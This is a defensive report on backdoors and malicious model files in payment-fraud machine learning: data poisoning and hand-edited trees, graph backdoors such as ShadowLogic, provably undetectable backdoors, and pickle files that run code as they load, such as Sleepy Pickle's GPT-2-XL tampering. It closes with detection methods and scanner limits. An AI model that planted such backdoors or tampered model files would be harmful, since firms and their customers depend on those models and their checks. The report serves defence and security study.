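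A value outside the normal range is easy to spot, so Pleiter and colleagues also set three features to their most common values, after checking that no clean example had all three. This trigger needed a poisoning rate of up to 3%. XGBoost was about as vulnerable as the transformers, and accuracy on clean data hardly changed in any of the tests.

A clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, took about twice as much poisoning on the loan data.

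Boosted trees have also failed against backdoors in malware detection, where the inputs are tables of facts about computer files. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes a trigger that used only eight of 2,351 features. With 0.25% of the training data poisoned, a boosted-tree detector did worse than random guessing on malware that carried the trigger. A neural network resisted the attack better. The values given to the trigger's features also matter, and *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines the trade-off between values that work well and values that are hard to detect.

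At the invented firm, 0.25% of the training data would be 25,000 payments, or two and a half times its total number of frauds.

### What the card fraud results show

The most relevant experiment used real card payments. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, designed an attack, also called CatBack, that can use categories as well as numbers:

1. The attacker replaces each category with a number based on how common it is.
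2. He trains his own model and searches for one set of changes that pushes its output towards the target label, while keeping the altered rows close to common values.
3. He applies the changes to a random share of the training rows, gives those rows the target label and converts the numbers back into categories.

The search needs gradients, which XGBoost does not provide. Tajalli and colleagues therefore designed the trigger on a neural network and found that it also worked on XGBoost.

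The card dataset has 284,807 transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The table shows the results for XGBoost with 1% of the data poisoned. The last column is an estimate of how many payments with the trigger would get the target label if there were no backdoor.

| Target label | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Expected without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 99.93% | 99.96% | About 0.2% |
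| Legitimate | 99.87% | 99.96% | About 99.8% |

The attack clearly made honest payments look fraudulent, which a merchant's competitor might want. The figure for "legitimate" means very little, because nearly all payments in the dataset are legitimate. For example, after a defence had removed a "fraud" backdoor from one neural network, the network still classified 0.15% of payments with the trigger as fraud, so it classified the other 99.85% as legitimate without a backdoor.

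A fraudster wants the "legitimate" backdoor, but this experiment barely tested it. A random 1% of the dataset is roughly 2,800 transactions, and only about five of them would be frauds. A better test would add the trigger only to frauds and count how many passed as legitimate. Also, 28 of the dataset's 30 columns are mathematical combinations of hidden fields, so nobody could choose their values by making a payment.

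Tajalli and colleagues repeated the attack on Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that trains models automatically. The attack succeeded every time with "fraud" as the target and 2% of the card data poisoned, and the service gave no warning. Outsourcing training would therefore not protect a firm that supplied poisoned data.

Models that read text have simpler triggers. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides whether a transaction needs a fraud review. It answers yes, with a confidence of 0.87, to a description of a new account making several high-value payments. If the description begins with the letters "cf", it answers no, with a confidence of 0.94. The attacker also trains the model on correctly labelled examples from other tasks, with the trigger added, so that the letters change only the fraud decision.

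### Editing the trees

Someone who can write to the saved model can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. Suppose a payment at the invented firm has a log-odds of 2.5, so its score is 0.924 and the firm blocks it. An insider then adds one tree to the file, which adds −4 to the log-odds of payments that carry the trigger and 0 to all others. With the trigger, the same payment has a log-odds of −1.5 and a score of 0.182, and it goes through.

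The added tree would let through any payment with the trigger that had scored below about 0.998. If the firm's test set does not contain the trigger, every score in it stays the same, and so do recall, precision and every other measure.

Changing an existing leaf would be cruder, because it would affect every payment that reached that leaf. If thousands of ordinary payments reached it each month, the firm's tests might show the difference. A new branch or tree can affect only the payments that contain the trigger.

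EKiML, a research tool described in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), can insert a hidden rule into a decision tree or random forest, either by adding training examples or by changing the saved trees directly. It can also search a model for such rules. *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2022) presents a fast way to insert a rule, but its method of extracting one requires solving a type of problem for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. This suggests that attack is easier than defence, though a search of a particular fraud model may still succeed.

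Owners can also use similar methods to prove that a copied model is theirs. *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2025) describes four ways to update boosted trees so that they give chosen answers to selected inputs. These watermarks had little effect on overall accuracy. A fraud team that uses watermarks should keep a record of them, since an inspector could mistake one for an attack.

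### Editing preprocessing, thresholds and scoring code

The backdoor may be in another part of the model, with the trees untouched. For example, the invented firm's imputer might fill in a missing device age with the median of 200 days. If an insider changed that value to 2,000 days, missing information would become the trigger, and anyone who hid their device details would look like a long-standing customer. A test set with enough frauds of this kind might reveal the change, but only if the firm ran the test through the edited imputer. Many teams save time by testing on features they have already prepared, so their tests would skip this step.

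An insider could also add an exception to the threshold, so that the firm blocked payments to one merchant only when they scored above 0.99. All the model's scores would remain correct, so the firm should compare final decisions as well as scores before each release.

Hall describes a similar attack in O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*. An insider adds a rule to the code that produces live scores, so that anyone who enters a strange combination of values, such as an age of 0 and 99 years at the same address, gets the outcome the insider wants. Hall presents this as plausible and does not claim that it has happened.

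Hall recommends version control for scoring code, limits on unrealistic inputs, and software that looks for unusual combinations of inputs. Limits would block a record showing a newborn with 99 years at one address, but a careful insider would choose values that are merely uncommon. Version control would be more useful if somebody reviewed each change, because a rule written in plain code is much easier to recognise than a number in one of a model's 200 trees.

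### Backdoors in neural networks and their graphs

The invented firm's downloaded base model is a neural network, which has no readable rules. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how an attacker can edit one without training it. Some neurons in a normal network respond to odd patterns but barely affect the output. The attacker strengthens a path from these neurons to the output so that they determine it when the trigger appears. The network performs about as well as before on ordinary inputs.

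An attacker can also leave the network's parameters unchanged and alter its computational graph, the list of operations that turns an input into an output. The security company HiddenLayer (2024) announced one such method, ShadowLogic. The attacker adds operations that check for the trigger and, if it is present, replace the output. These are ordinary calculations, so the file contains no separate malicious program.

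Further training changes a network's weights but normally leaves its operations in place, so a firm that adapted such a model to its own payments would keep the backdoor. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* reports that the company has demonstrated the method on image classifiers and a language model. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) reports that the backdoor survives conversion to other file formats. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) describes using the technique to bypass language models' safeguards. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks. None of these demonstrations involved payment data.

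The invented firm has some protection because the base model's output is only one feature in its boosted trees. If a backdoor in the base model could lower the log-odds by at most 0.2, the payment with log-odds of 2.5 would still score 0.909 and the firm would block it. The firm can measure this limit by varying the feature across its full range and recording how far the final scores move.

### How far testing can go

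Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors because the trigger is rare. Suppose one in 10 million legitimate payments carries the trigger by chance. A test set of a million payments would have less than a 10% chance of containing one. Any such payment would almost certainly be legitimate, so a lower fraud score for it would not count as an error.

The firm could search for triggers by changing the features of known frauds and checking whether their scores fall sharply. This takes little computation if the trigger uses only one feature. The European retail bank's model has 87 features, so trying 20 values for each would mean testing 1,740 changes. Changing three features at a time would give about 848 million combinations, and testing each one on 1,000 frauds would require about 848 billion scores.

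Boosted trees are easier to inspect, because the firm can read every leaf. A leaf value of −4 looks suspicious next to the 0.38 in the earlier example, but an attacker could spread the effect over 40 trees that each contribute −0.1. The firm should also run its training data through the saved model and count the payments that reach each leaf. If the training settings require at least 50 payments in a leaf, a leaf that no payments reach can't have come from training on that data. This check would miss a backdoor learned from 60 poisoned examples.

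Repeating the training is a stronger test. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes this for firms that pay someone else to train a model. The invented firm could train its trees again on a separate machine, with the same data, code, settings and random numbers, and compare the two models. They should match almost exactly, so an edited leaf or added tree would stand out. The test would miss a backdoor introduced by changing the data or code, because both models would contain it.

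### Backdoor detectors on tabular data

Specialised detectors come mostly from image research and examine the internals of neural networks. The table shows how five defences performed against CatBack when 2% of the data was poisoned.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Finds training examples that cause unusual activity in the network | Failed in more than 75% of cases |
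| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small change that forces one label | No alarms |
| Beatrix | Looks for unusual correlations inside the network | No alarms |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons, then trains the network again briefly | On card data, cut attack success to 0.15% in one network but only to 91.5% in another |
| Isolation Forest | Flags rows unlike the rest of the data | Found none of 520 poisoned rows in census data |

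Part of this failure comes from how the defences score models with only two labels, rather than from CatBack's stealth. Neural Cleanse measures how far each label lies from the median of all the labels and divides that by the typical distance. Two labels are always equally far from their median, so the score is about 0.67 however suspicious the model is, well below the alarm level of 2. Nearly all the published scores for two-label datasets are about 0.67, for attacked and clean models alike. Most of the Beatrix results are the logarithm of the same number, which suggests the same fault. Neither method, used this way, could flag a backdoored fraud model whose only labels are "fraud" and "legitimate".

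Pleiter and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse fails with two labels, so they tried every plausible value of each feature instead. They found that changing one important feature could move most predictions to a single label even in a clean model. A fraud model would probably behave the same way, since a very large payment from a new device may score high wherever it comes from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that a search for small triggers can miss a trigger spread across many inputs.

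Spectral Signatures did better in the tests by Pleiter and colleagues, where it separated most of the poisoned examples from the clean ones. When they then changed the trigger to values common among examples with the target label, it mostly failed. The defence also requires the poisoned training data, which a firm that downloads a finished model does not have.

A defender using Fine-Pruning has to guess how many neurons to remove. In one test by Pleiter and colleagues, Fine-Pruning reduced attack success from 99.7% to 4.2% and clean accuracy from 95.4% to 92.1%, but they had to remove about half the neurons in the pruned layers to achieve this. They knew when to stop because they had the trigger and could measure attack success, whereas a real defender would not have the trigger.

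Regular retraining may weaken a backdoor, but a firm cannot rely on it. When Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in the data and retrained their models, the attack's success rate on the census data fell to 19% for one network and stayed at 99% for another.

### What the proof of undetectable backdoors covers

Better detectors may never find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to find with any realistic amount of computing. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company then sells the bank's customers advice on how to change a few insignificant digits in their applications to guarantee approval.

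One of their methods works on any model and uses digital signatures. The attacker has a secret key that creates signatures and a public key that can only check them. He adds a checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer.

The proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. If they do exist, nobody without the secret key can find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs would not help anyone create a new one. However, an inspector who could read the model might notice the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

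This method would be awkward on card payments. A common digital signature takes 512 bits, while an amount between 1p and £1,000 has only 100,000 possible values, so it can hold about 17 bits. An attacker could use a much shorter code, but then the firm might find it by trying every amount. A model that read long text fields would give the attacker more room for a signature.

The paper's other method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker runs the correct training program on the correct data, but replaces the random numbers with others that only look random. An inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe are infeasible to detect the difference. One version relies on the same kind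 of problem as much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. This trigger is easier to copy than the signature method's, because the attacker makes the same change to every input.

The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues matters most for the invented firm's base model, which someone else trained with random numbers that the firm cannot check. The proof does not cover boosted trees, or networks that train all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether their fully hidden backdoors would survive further training. Simpler backdoors can still be easy to find, such as a tree with a leaf of −4 added by an insider.

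### Checking payments as they arrive

A firm that cannot prove its model has no backdoor can look for the trigger in live payments. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to each input and averaging the model's answers. Suppose the trigger in the −4 example required an exact amount, and the firm scored the payment at that amount and 19 nearby ones. The single very low score would pull the average down to 0.887, low enough to avoid a block. The median would be 0.924. The method works only if the trigger is smaller than the random changes, and it does not suit a trigger based on a merchant code, which has no nearby values.

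Hall suggests also scoring payments with a trusted, simpler model and sending large disagreements to an analyst. The invented firm already keeps an older model to look for slow poisoning. If that model scores a payment at 0.92 and the current one scores it at 0.18, an analyst should review the payment before the money leaves. The two models should not share an encoder or lookup table, because one edit to a shared component could compromise both.

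Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this kind of defence mathematically. In their game, a trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker alters a model to misclassify it while changing very few other answers. The defender then receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for some very general types of program.

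A single decision tree is easier to defend if all inputs are equally likely. Each yes-or-no question then halves the remaining inputs, so a backdoor that affects only one input in 10 million must lie behind about 24 questions, and an unusually long path is a warning sign. In payment data, one question about a rare merchant can isolate a handful of customers, so path length is less informative. Christiano and colleagues also analyse only one tree, while the invented firm's model adds the outputs of many.

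The firm could instead count how many payments reach each leaf. Hall gives the example of a leaf that held 0.1% of the training data but receives 75% of live traffic within an hour. A fraud group would be more discreet. But if 200 payments in a month reached a leaf that had held almost no training data, the firm should hold the next payment that reaches it and find out who changed the model.

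## How loading a model file can run an attacker's code

Counting the payments that reach each leaf, or retraining the model, can expose an edited tree. Neither check would find code added to the model file to run when the file is loaded.

The invented firm saves its model and preprocessing in one pickle file because pickle can store almost any Python object, but that flexibility also makes the format dangerous.

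### How pickle rebuilds an object

In memory, a model is a set of linked objects. Pickle saves them as a list of short instructions for rebuilding them. To load the file, a small interpreter inside Python called the pickle machine carries out the instructions in order. It keeps its working values on a stack, with the newest on top. Some instructions add a number or text to the stack, and others combine values into a list or a table. When the machine reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the value on top.

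*Never a dill moment* (2021), an article from the security company Trail of Bits, traces a harmless file that contains only data, a list of three items: the number 1, the text "2" and a small table that links 3 to 4. The machine puts an empty list on the stack, then adds the number, the text and an empty table. It fills in the table, moves all three items into the list and stops.

Besides lists and numbers, a fraud model contains parts such as its imputer, which is built from a class, a template that the machine-learning library defines. Pickle saves the name of the class and the imputer's own data, such as the median device age of 200 days. To rebuild the imputer, the machine uses two further instructions. GLOBAL imports a class or function by name, and REDUCE calls it with values from the stack and puts the result back there.

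Legitimate model files routinely use both instructions, but by default Python does not check whether the named function is related to a model. An attacker can therefore name any function in any package on the machine that loads the file, and choose its inputs. Importing a function can be dangerous even if the file never calls it, because Python runs a module's code when it first imports the module.

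The pickle machine can do a lot of harm because it calls ordinary Python functions. These can use loops, conditions and arithmetic, which the machine itself lacks. Python's official *pickle* documentation warns that the module "is not secure" and that users should load only data they trust. The warning applies to all six versions of the format.

### A file that prints one line

The documentation includes a tiny file, 35 bytes long, whose only effect is to print "hello world". It has six instructions.

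| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports a function that passes commands to the operating system | Function |
| MARK | Marks where the function's inputs begin | Function, mark |
| STRING | Adds the text of a command that prints "hello world" | Function, mark, text |
| TUPLE | Bundles everything above the mark | Function, bundle |
| REDUCE | Calls the function, and "hello world" appears on the screen | 0 |
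| STOP | Returns the top value | Empty |

The words appear at the fifth step, while Python is still loading the file and before the program has a model to test or use for predictions. Loading then returns 0, the operating system's signal that the command succeeded, instead of a model. If the invented firm's scoring service loaded this file, it would fail when it tried to score the first payment with that 0, but the command would already have run.

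A careful attacker would make sure the victim still received a working model. Trail of Bits took the file with the three-item list and added a call that prints "Hello World!". Loading the altered file printed the message and then returned the same list. A data scientist who tested a fraud model altered this way would get the same score for every payment as from the original model.

Code can also run when loading fails. ReversingLabs, a software security company, made a pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk, with a faulty instruction just before STOP. Python reported an error, but only after writing the text, because it carries out each instruction as it reads it. Someone who saw the error might blame a bad download and try again, which would run the code a second time.

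A program that loads a pickle file directly from a website may run its code before anyone can check the whole file, because pickle can start rebuilding an object while the rest of the file is still arriving. Python's simplest command for displaying a pickle file works by loading it, so it can also run an attacker's code. The documentation recommends pickletools instead, which can list the file's instructions without executing them.

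### Code outside the file

Pickle normally saves the names of functions and classes, without their code. Python's developers chose this design so that programmers could fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved earlier.

An approved model file can behave differently after someone changes the packages it depends on. Suppose the invented firm keeps the code for its own features in an internal package. If an insider altered that package on the scoring machines, the approved file would use the altered code the next time it was loaded. Comparing the live file with the approved copy would show no difference, so the firm has to protect the packages on the scoring machines as carefully as the model file.

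### Which model files use pickle

Fraud teams may not realise how many of their files depend on pickle, because the tools have other names.

Pickle is the standard format for saving models from scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, according to skops, a project that offers a safer way to save them. Many teams use joblib, which handles large tables of numbers more efficiently. scikit-learn's *Model persistence* lists joblib as "pickle based" and says that loading its files can also run arbitrary code. The same is true of cloudpickle, which can save a team's custom code inside the model file. That makes a model easier to move, but reviewers who read only the repository can miss changes to the custom code.

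PyTorch is a library for neural networks, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of a network. ReversingLabs explains that the format is essentially a compressed pickle file. Newer versions of PyTorch restrict what a checkpoint can call, but old checkpoints and old loading code are still in use. The invented firm's base model could easily be a PyTorch checkpoint.

The boosted-tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM have their own formats, which store the trees without pickle. But teams often put the trees inside a scikit-learn pipeline with the encoder and imputer, and pickle the whole pipeline. Loading that file can then run code, although the trees alone could have been saved in a safer format.

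**Models in MLflow.** MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* gives the same warning about models saved with pickle or cloudpickle. MLflow's developers plan to make safer formats the default, but changing the default will not affect files already in a registry.

File extensions such as .joblib and .pth do not reliably show whether a file can run code. The risk also extends beyond pickle. JFrog, another security company, notes in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that models saved with Keras, a different neural-network library, can run code through a component called a Lambda layer.

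According to joblib's *Serialization and memory-mapped loading*, joblib is safe only for files written by a team's own code or by collaborators under its control. At the invented firm, the monthly fraud model may not meet this condition, though many firms would assume theirs does. Experimental runs can write to the same storage, so the file the scoring service loads may no longer be the one the training job produced.

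### What the code can reach

Code hidden in a model file runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. The operating system does not distinguish the attacker's instructions from the firm's, so what the code can steal or change depends on where the firm loads the file.

| Where the firm loads model files | Reason | What hidden code could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist's laptop or notebook | Trying out a downloaded model | Saved logins, repository tokens, copies of payment histories |
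| Training job | Adapting the base model | Labelled payments, passwords in environment variables, write access to other models |
| Evaluation job | Comparing new and old models | The protected test set, the test results, other candidate models |
| Scoring service | Scoring live payments | Customer data, the model in memory, passwords for the feature platform |

The evaluation job deserves more attention than it usually gets because the usual tests require loading the model file, which can run code hidden in it. Staff may overlook this if they regard testing as the step that makes a model safe to use. If the job also calculates recall and writes the result to the tracking server, the hidden code could replace a poor figure with a good one. It could also copy the protected test set, from which a fraud group could learn which methods the firm checks for and which it has not yet noticed.

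On the scoring service, the attacker's code may run many times. Joblib's documentation describes a typical server where several worker processes each load the same model. If the invented firm had 20 workers, the code would run 20 times when a new model went live, and again whenever the workers restarted, even if the restart was meant to clear a strange fault.

A file can also affect live payments without becoming the approved model. Suppose a data scientist downloads a base model and loads it in a notebook to evaluate it. Loading the file runs hidden code, which uses the notebook's saved login to overwrite the approved fraud model in artifact storage. The data scientist rejects and deletes the base model, but the scoring service loads the attacker's replacement at its next restart. The release staff had no reason to examine the download, because nobody had proposed to release it.

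The firm can reduce this risk by first loading outside files on a machine with no customer data, saved passwords or internet connection. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) acknowledges that such barriers work. An attacker who hides code in a file usually does not know what kind of machine will load it, and limited permissions or blocked outgoing traffic can prevent serious damage.

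These barriers protect the scoring service less well. The firm could deny the service internet access and permission to change stored models, but the service must still hold the fraud model, receive payments and return scores. An attacker's code running there could therefore change the scores without a password or an outside connection.

### Changing the fraud model as it loads

In 2021, Trail of Bits pointed out that code in a pickle file could alter the model while Python was loading it. The change could depend on the time of day, the time zone, or the computer's name or IP address. A model might therefore behave correctly during testing but not on the machine where it is later used.

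Trail of Bits built working demonstrations in 2024 and called the technique Sleepy Pickle. In one, the hidden code changed a small part of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that it gave dangerous medical advice. The code first checked the machine's time zone to decide whether to make the change. Because the attack altered so few weights, it could add less than 0.1% to the file's size. Another demonstration left the weights unchanged but replaced the function that produced the model's answers. The new function recorded users' private data and returned it to anyone who entered a secret word. Trail of Bits ran these attacks on its own models and reported no criminal use of the technique.

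At the invented firm, the attack could go as follows:

1. The evaluation job loads the new fraud model. Hidden code sees from the computer's name that this is not a scoring machine, and does nothing.
2. The model passes its tests, and staff approve it.
3. The scoring service loads the same file. This time the code lowers the starting value, b, by 0.5 in memory.
4. Payments that should score between 0.9 and about 0.937 now score below 0.9, so the firm no longer blocks them automatically.

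A fraud group would probably want code with a narrower effect. It could replace the scoring function with one that gave 0.2 to payments at a single merchant and the correct score to all others. It could also be active for only two hours a month. At the normal rate, about 27 of the firm's 10,000 monthly frauds would fall within those two hours, so missing them all would lower monthly recall by less than 0.3 percentage points. The group could make hundreds of its own payments in that time.

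Checks for edited trees would not detect the attacker's code, because the trees in the file are correct. Someone who opened the file safely and compared its leaves with those of a retrained model would find them identical.

The attack alters the model only in memory, but the pickle file that does this stays on the disk unless someone deletes it, and an investigator can read its instructions. The attacker's extra instructions also make the file different from the one the training job wrote, so comparing the complete files would reveal them unless they were there from the start, for example because someone had changed the training code that saved the file. Trail of Bits therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the attack leaves no trace on the disk and that no static comparison can detect the change.

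Trail of Bits notes that even a pickle file with no model in it can corrupt a model that the same program loads. For example, the invented firm's scoring service might read its table of risky locations from a pickle file that a supplier sends every week. If the firm checked only the model file, an attacker at the supplier could still change the scores.

The firm could detect many of these changes by scoring payments twice. Each night, a separate machine would rescore that day's live payments from their features, using a copy of the trees in a format that cannot run code. Boosted trees can quickly score the firm's daily volume of about 330,000 payments. If the copy gave a payment 0.92 and the live service had given it 0.2, something would be wrong with the live model. The live scores used in this comparison should come from the records of the decision system that received them, because code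 inside the scoring service could falsify that service's own records.

Checking a sample would often be enough. If the hidden code had changed the scores of 200 payments, a random 1% sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one. This method would miss a backdoor in the trees themselves, since both copies would contain it.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Three security companies have described harmful pickle files they found on Hugging Face. All three sell products that detect such files, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but each published enough detail to show what the code did.

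JFrog's 2024 account covers the most files. The company scanned new uploads several times a day and counted about 100 models with what it called "real, harmful payloads". One example only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog also said that most of the "malicious" code came from researchers or from people hoping to earn a reward for reporting a flaw, so the count is a poor guide to how many criminals were using the site.

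The model that worried JFrog most came from a new user called baller423. Loading it opened a connection to an outside server and let whoever controlled that server run commands on the victim's machine. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network. Similar models soon appeared with other addresses, and one had a warning on its page not to download it. JFrog took these details as signs that the models' creators might be researchers, though it criticised them for publishing working attack code.

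JFrog loaded the code on an isolated machine to find out what the people who wrote it wanted. The machine had fake secrets and the software a data scientist would normally have. It connected to the server, but nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day. This is consistent with either a researcher's experiment or a criminal who recognised the trap.

Several people reported to Hugging Face that another model, from a user in the same group, was dangerous, and the site blocked it. JFrog takes the reports as a sign that these people were victims, and its account has no stronger evidence that anyone was. They may have loaded the model, or they may have noticed the code without running it. JFrog describes no theft or damage.

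ReversingLabs (2025) announced two more malicious models in February and named the technique nullifAI. The models' code also gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded them, and Hugging Face's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of ReversingLabs reporting them on 20 January.

These two models looked more like a test than a campaign. They did not imitate a popular model, and they were packed in a way that PyTorch's standard loading function could not open, so a victim would have had to unpack the file by another method first. ReversingLabs named no victims.

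The files in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* look much more like the work of criminals or spies. One suspicious account uploaded several PyTorch files that, when loaded, downloaded and started a program that gives an outsider lasting remote control of the machine. The program ran on Linux, which most cloud training machines use, and contacted a server whose owners had hidden its location behind a commercial internet service. Rapid7 identified the program as VShell, a tool that security testers once used and attackers have since adopted.

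Two of Rapid7's files were only 495 bytes long, while the 6,200 leaf values in the PixSim fraud scorer would take up about 25,000 bytes. Anyone who loaded one of these files expecting a useful model would have noticed at once that there was none. The attackers may have planned to use the files on machines they had already entered, where a download from Hugging Face would look like normal work. Rapid7 showed that the malware was real but did not name anyone who had loaded it.

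A fraud team that never downloads models from strangers would have avoided all the Hugging Face files. It would still be exposed if someone replaced a model file in its own storage, as IBM's testers did at two client companies. Those tests are better evidence of the danger to a payment firm than any of the Hugging Face cases, although the clients had agreed to be tested.

### The LeRobot flaw

Pickle can also run an attacker's code without a model file. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source software for training and running robots, includes a policy server that runs a model on one machine and sends instructions to a robot elsewhere. LeRobot used pickle to read some of the data the two exchanged over the network.

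VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-25874. The connection had no login or encryption, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could send it a pickled message and run code on it. The robot's side of the connection had the same weakness. VulnCheck rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 0.5.1 as affected.

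The Hacker News (2026) reported that an intruder could use the flaw to steal passwords, access keys and model files, and then move on to other machines. A researcher had reported the flaw in December 2025. The LeRobot team replied in January that the code was experimental and needed to be almost completely rewritten, and that the project had mainly been a research tool. The flaw was still unfixed when Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck published details in April. He pointed out that the programmers had added comments to silence a security tool that warned them about it, and that Hugging Face itself had developed a safer format for model data.

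The developers planned to release a fix in version 0.6.0, but Hugging Face's announcement of that version, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (7 July 2026), mentions neither the flaw nor a fix. Anyone who uses the policy server should check the code or the detailed release notes before assuming the new version is safe.

Lobstein successfully tested his attack on version 0.4.3. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the flaw's record in a public register, includes an assessment from CISA, the American government's cyber security agency. On 24 April, the day after the register published the flaw, CISA classed its exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), which means that a working demonstration existed, not that a real user had been attacked.

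Fraud systems also pass data between machines. At the invented firm, the feature platform sends each payment's features to the scoring service, and a programmer might have used pickle for these messages because it handles any Python object without extra work. An intruder on the internal network could then run code on the scoring service without touching the model file, the registry or artifact storage. The firm should search its code for every place that reads pickled data, including messages, cached results and lookup tables.

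### Whether criminals have used this against fraud systems

The cases from JFrog, ReversingLabs, Rapid7 and VulnCheck show that the attack works, that people have put working malware in model files, and that even the company behind a safer format has shipped software with this flaw. None of the cases involved a fraud detection system, and none of the accounts names an organisation that lost money or data. The cases can't be used to estimate how often criminals succeed.

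Victims might not know that a model file caused the breach. Once code hidden in the file has stolen a password or installed a remote-control program, the intruder can do everything else through ordinary logins. An investigator who found the program on a training machine months later might never connect it with a file that a data scientist had loaded once and deleted.

The invented firm can make that connection easier to find. Python can notify a monitoring program of the name of each class or function that pickle imports. A fraud model normally imports the same few items every month, mostly from scikit-learn, XGBoost and the firm's own package. If the next model also imported a function that runs operating-system commands, the firm would have good reason to stop the release. It should send these notices to another machine immediately, because the function could run a moment later and start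 deleting records.

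## Model scanners, restricted loading and safer file formats

A record of the functions a model file imports helps the invented firm investigate an attack, but the harmful code may already have run by then. Three kinds of defence can act earlier. A model scanner checks the file for signs of malicious code before anyone loads it. A restricted loader runs only operations on an approved list. A safer file format stores the model as data and has no general way to call a function.

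### How scanners search a file

Most scanners are static and read a file's pickle instructions without running them. They compare the name of each function or class that the file would import with a denylist of functions that could do harm. The open-source scanners PickleScan and ModelScan work this way. A dynamic scanner instead loads the file on an isolated machine and monitors the code's requests to the operating system.

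Hugging Face runs several scanners on each uploaded file and leaves users to decide whether to trust it. According to *SafePickle* (2026), most scanners look only at a file's imports and often label harmless models as malicious.

A denylist can never be complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that a denylist's developers would have to find every dangerous import in virtually every Python library. To demonstrate the problem, the company uploaded a harmful test file to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners did not flag it. Scanners also have bugs. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four flaws in PickleScan, which its developers had fixed by version 0.0.23, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (December 2025) announced three further critical flaws.

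Software updates can make scanners raise false alarms. Promptfoo's *Open sourcing ModelAudit*, a scanner developer's account, explains that the same random forest produces different instructions depending on whether a team saves it with pickle, joblib or skops, and that a new version of Python can also change them. If the invented firm upgraded Python between two monthly releases, its scanner might flag a clean model.

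### How often scanners are wrong

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, tested two scanners on 336 models, 252 harmless and 84 malicious. Nearly all the malicious models came from Hugging Face, and the researchers built two of them.

ModelScan missed nine of the malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 of the harmless ones. Five of the nine called functions that were missing from its denylist, and three loaded further content that a static scan could not inspect. ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner, raised no false alarms but missed 40 malicious models because its list of suspicious behaviour did not include reading and writing files.

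Suppose one in 1,000 models the invented firm might download is malicious. At ModelScan's error rates, the scanner would raise about 63 false alarms for every 1,000 downloads and would probably flag the one malicious file. Staff who had investigated dozens of false alarms might well dismiss the correct one.

If the attacker is like those in the test, a clean result would reduce the chance that a file was malicious from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,700. But anyone can download an open-source scanner, so a careful attacker can check a file against it before sending it. A clean result is then very weak evidence that the file is safe.

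### PyTorch's weights_only setting

A restricted loader uses an allowlist of permitted functions and classes, and stops when a file refers to anything else. It can therefore block a function that nobody has yet used in an attack.

PyTorch restricts loading through a setting called weights_only. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the setting permits only what is needed to load a plain table of a network's parameters and some basic types, and it blocks new imports during loading. The network's code has to be supplied separately, which PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* recommends, warning that models "are programs".

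Since version 2.6, PyTorch has enabled weights_only by default unless the programmer supplies a different pickle module. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki warned developers that files containing a whole network object, not just its parameters, would now fail to load. The error message lists two solutions, which are to add the missing function to the allowlist or to turn the protection off. Both are recommended only for trusted files, but a data scientist with a deadline may turn the protection off anyway.

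A library can also turn off PyTorch's weights_only setting for its users. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and found that 219 contained at least one model that weights_only would reject. One library, flair, had disabled the setting in its own loading function so that its models would work. A firm that used flair would lose the protection without changing any setting itself.

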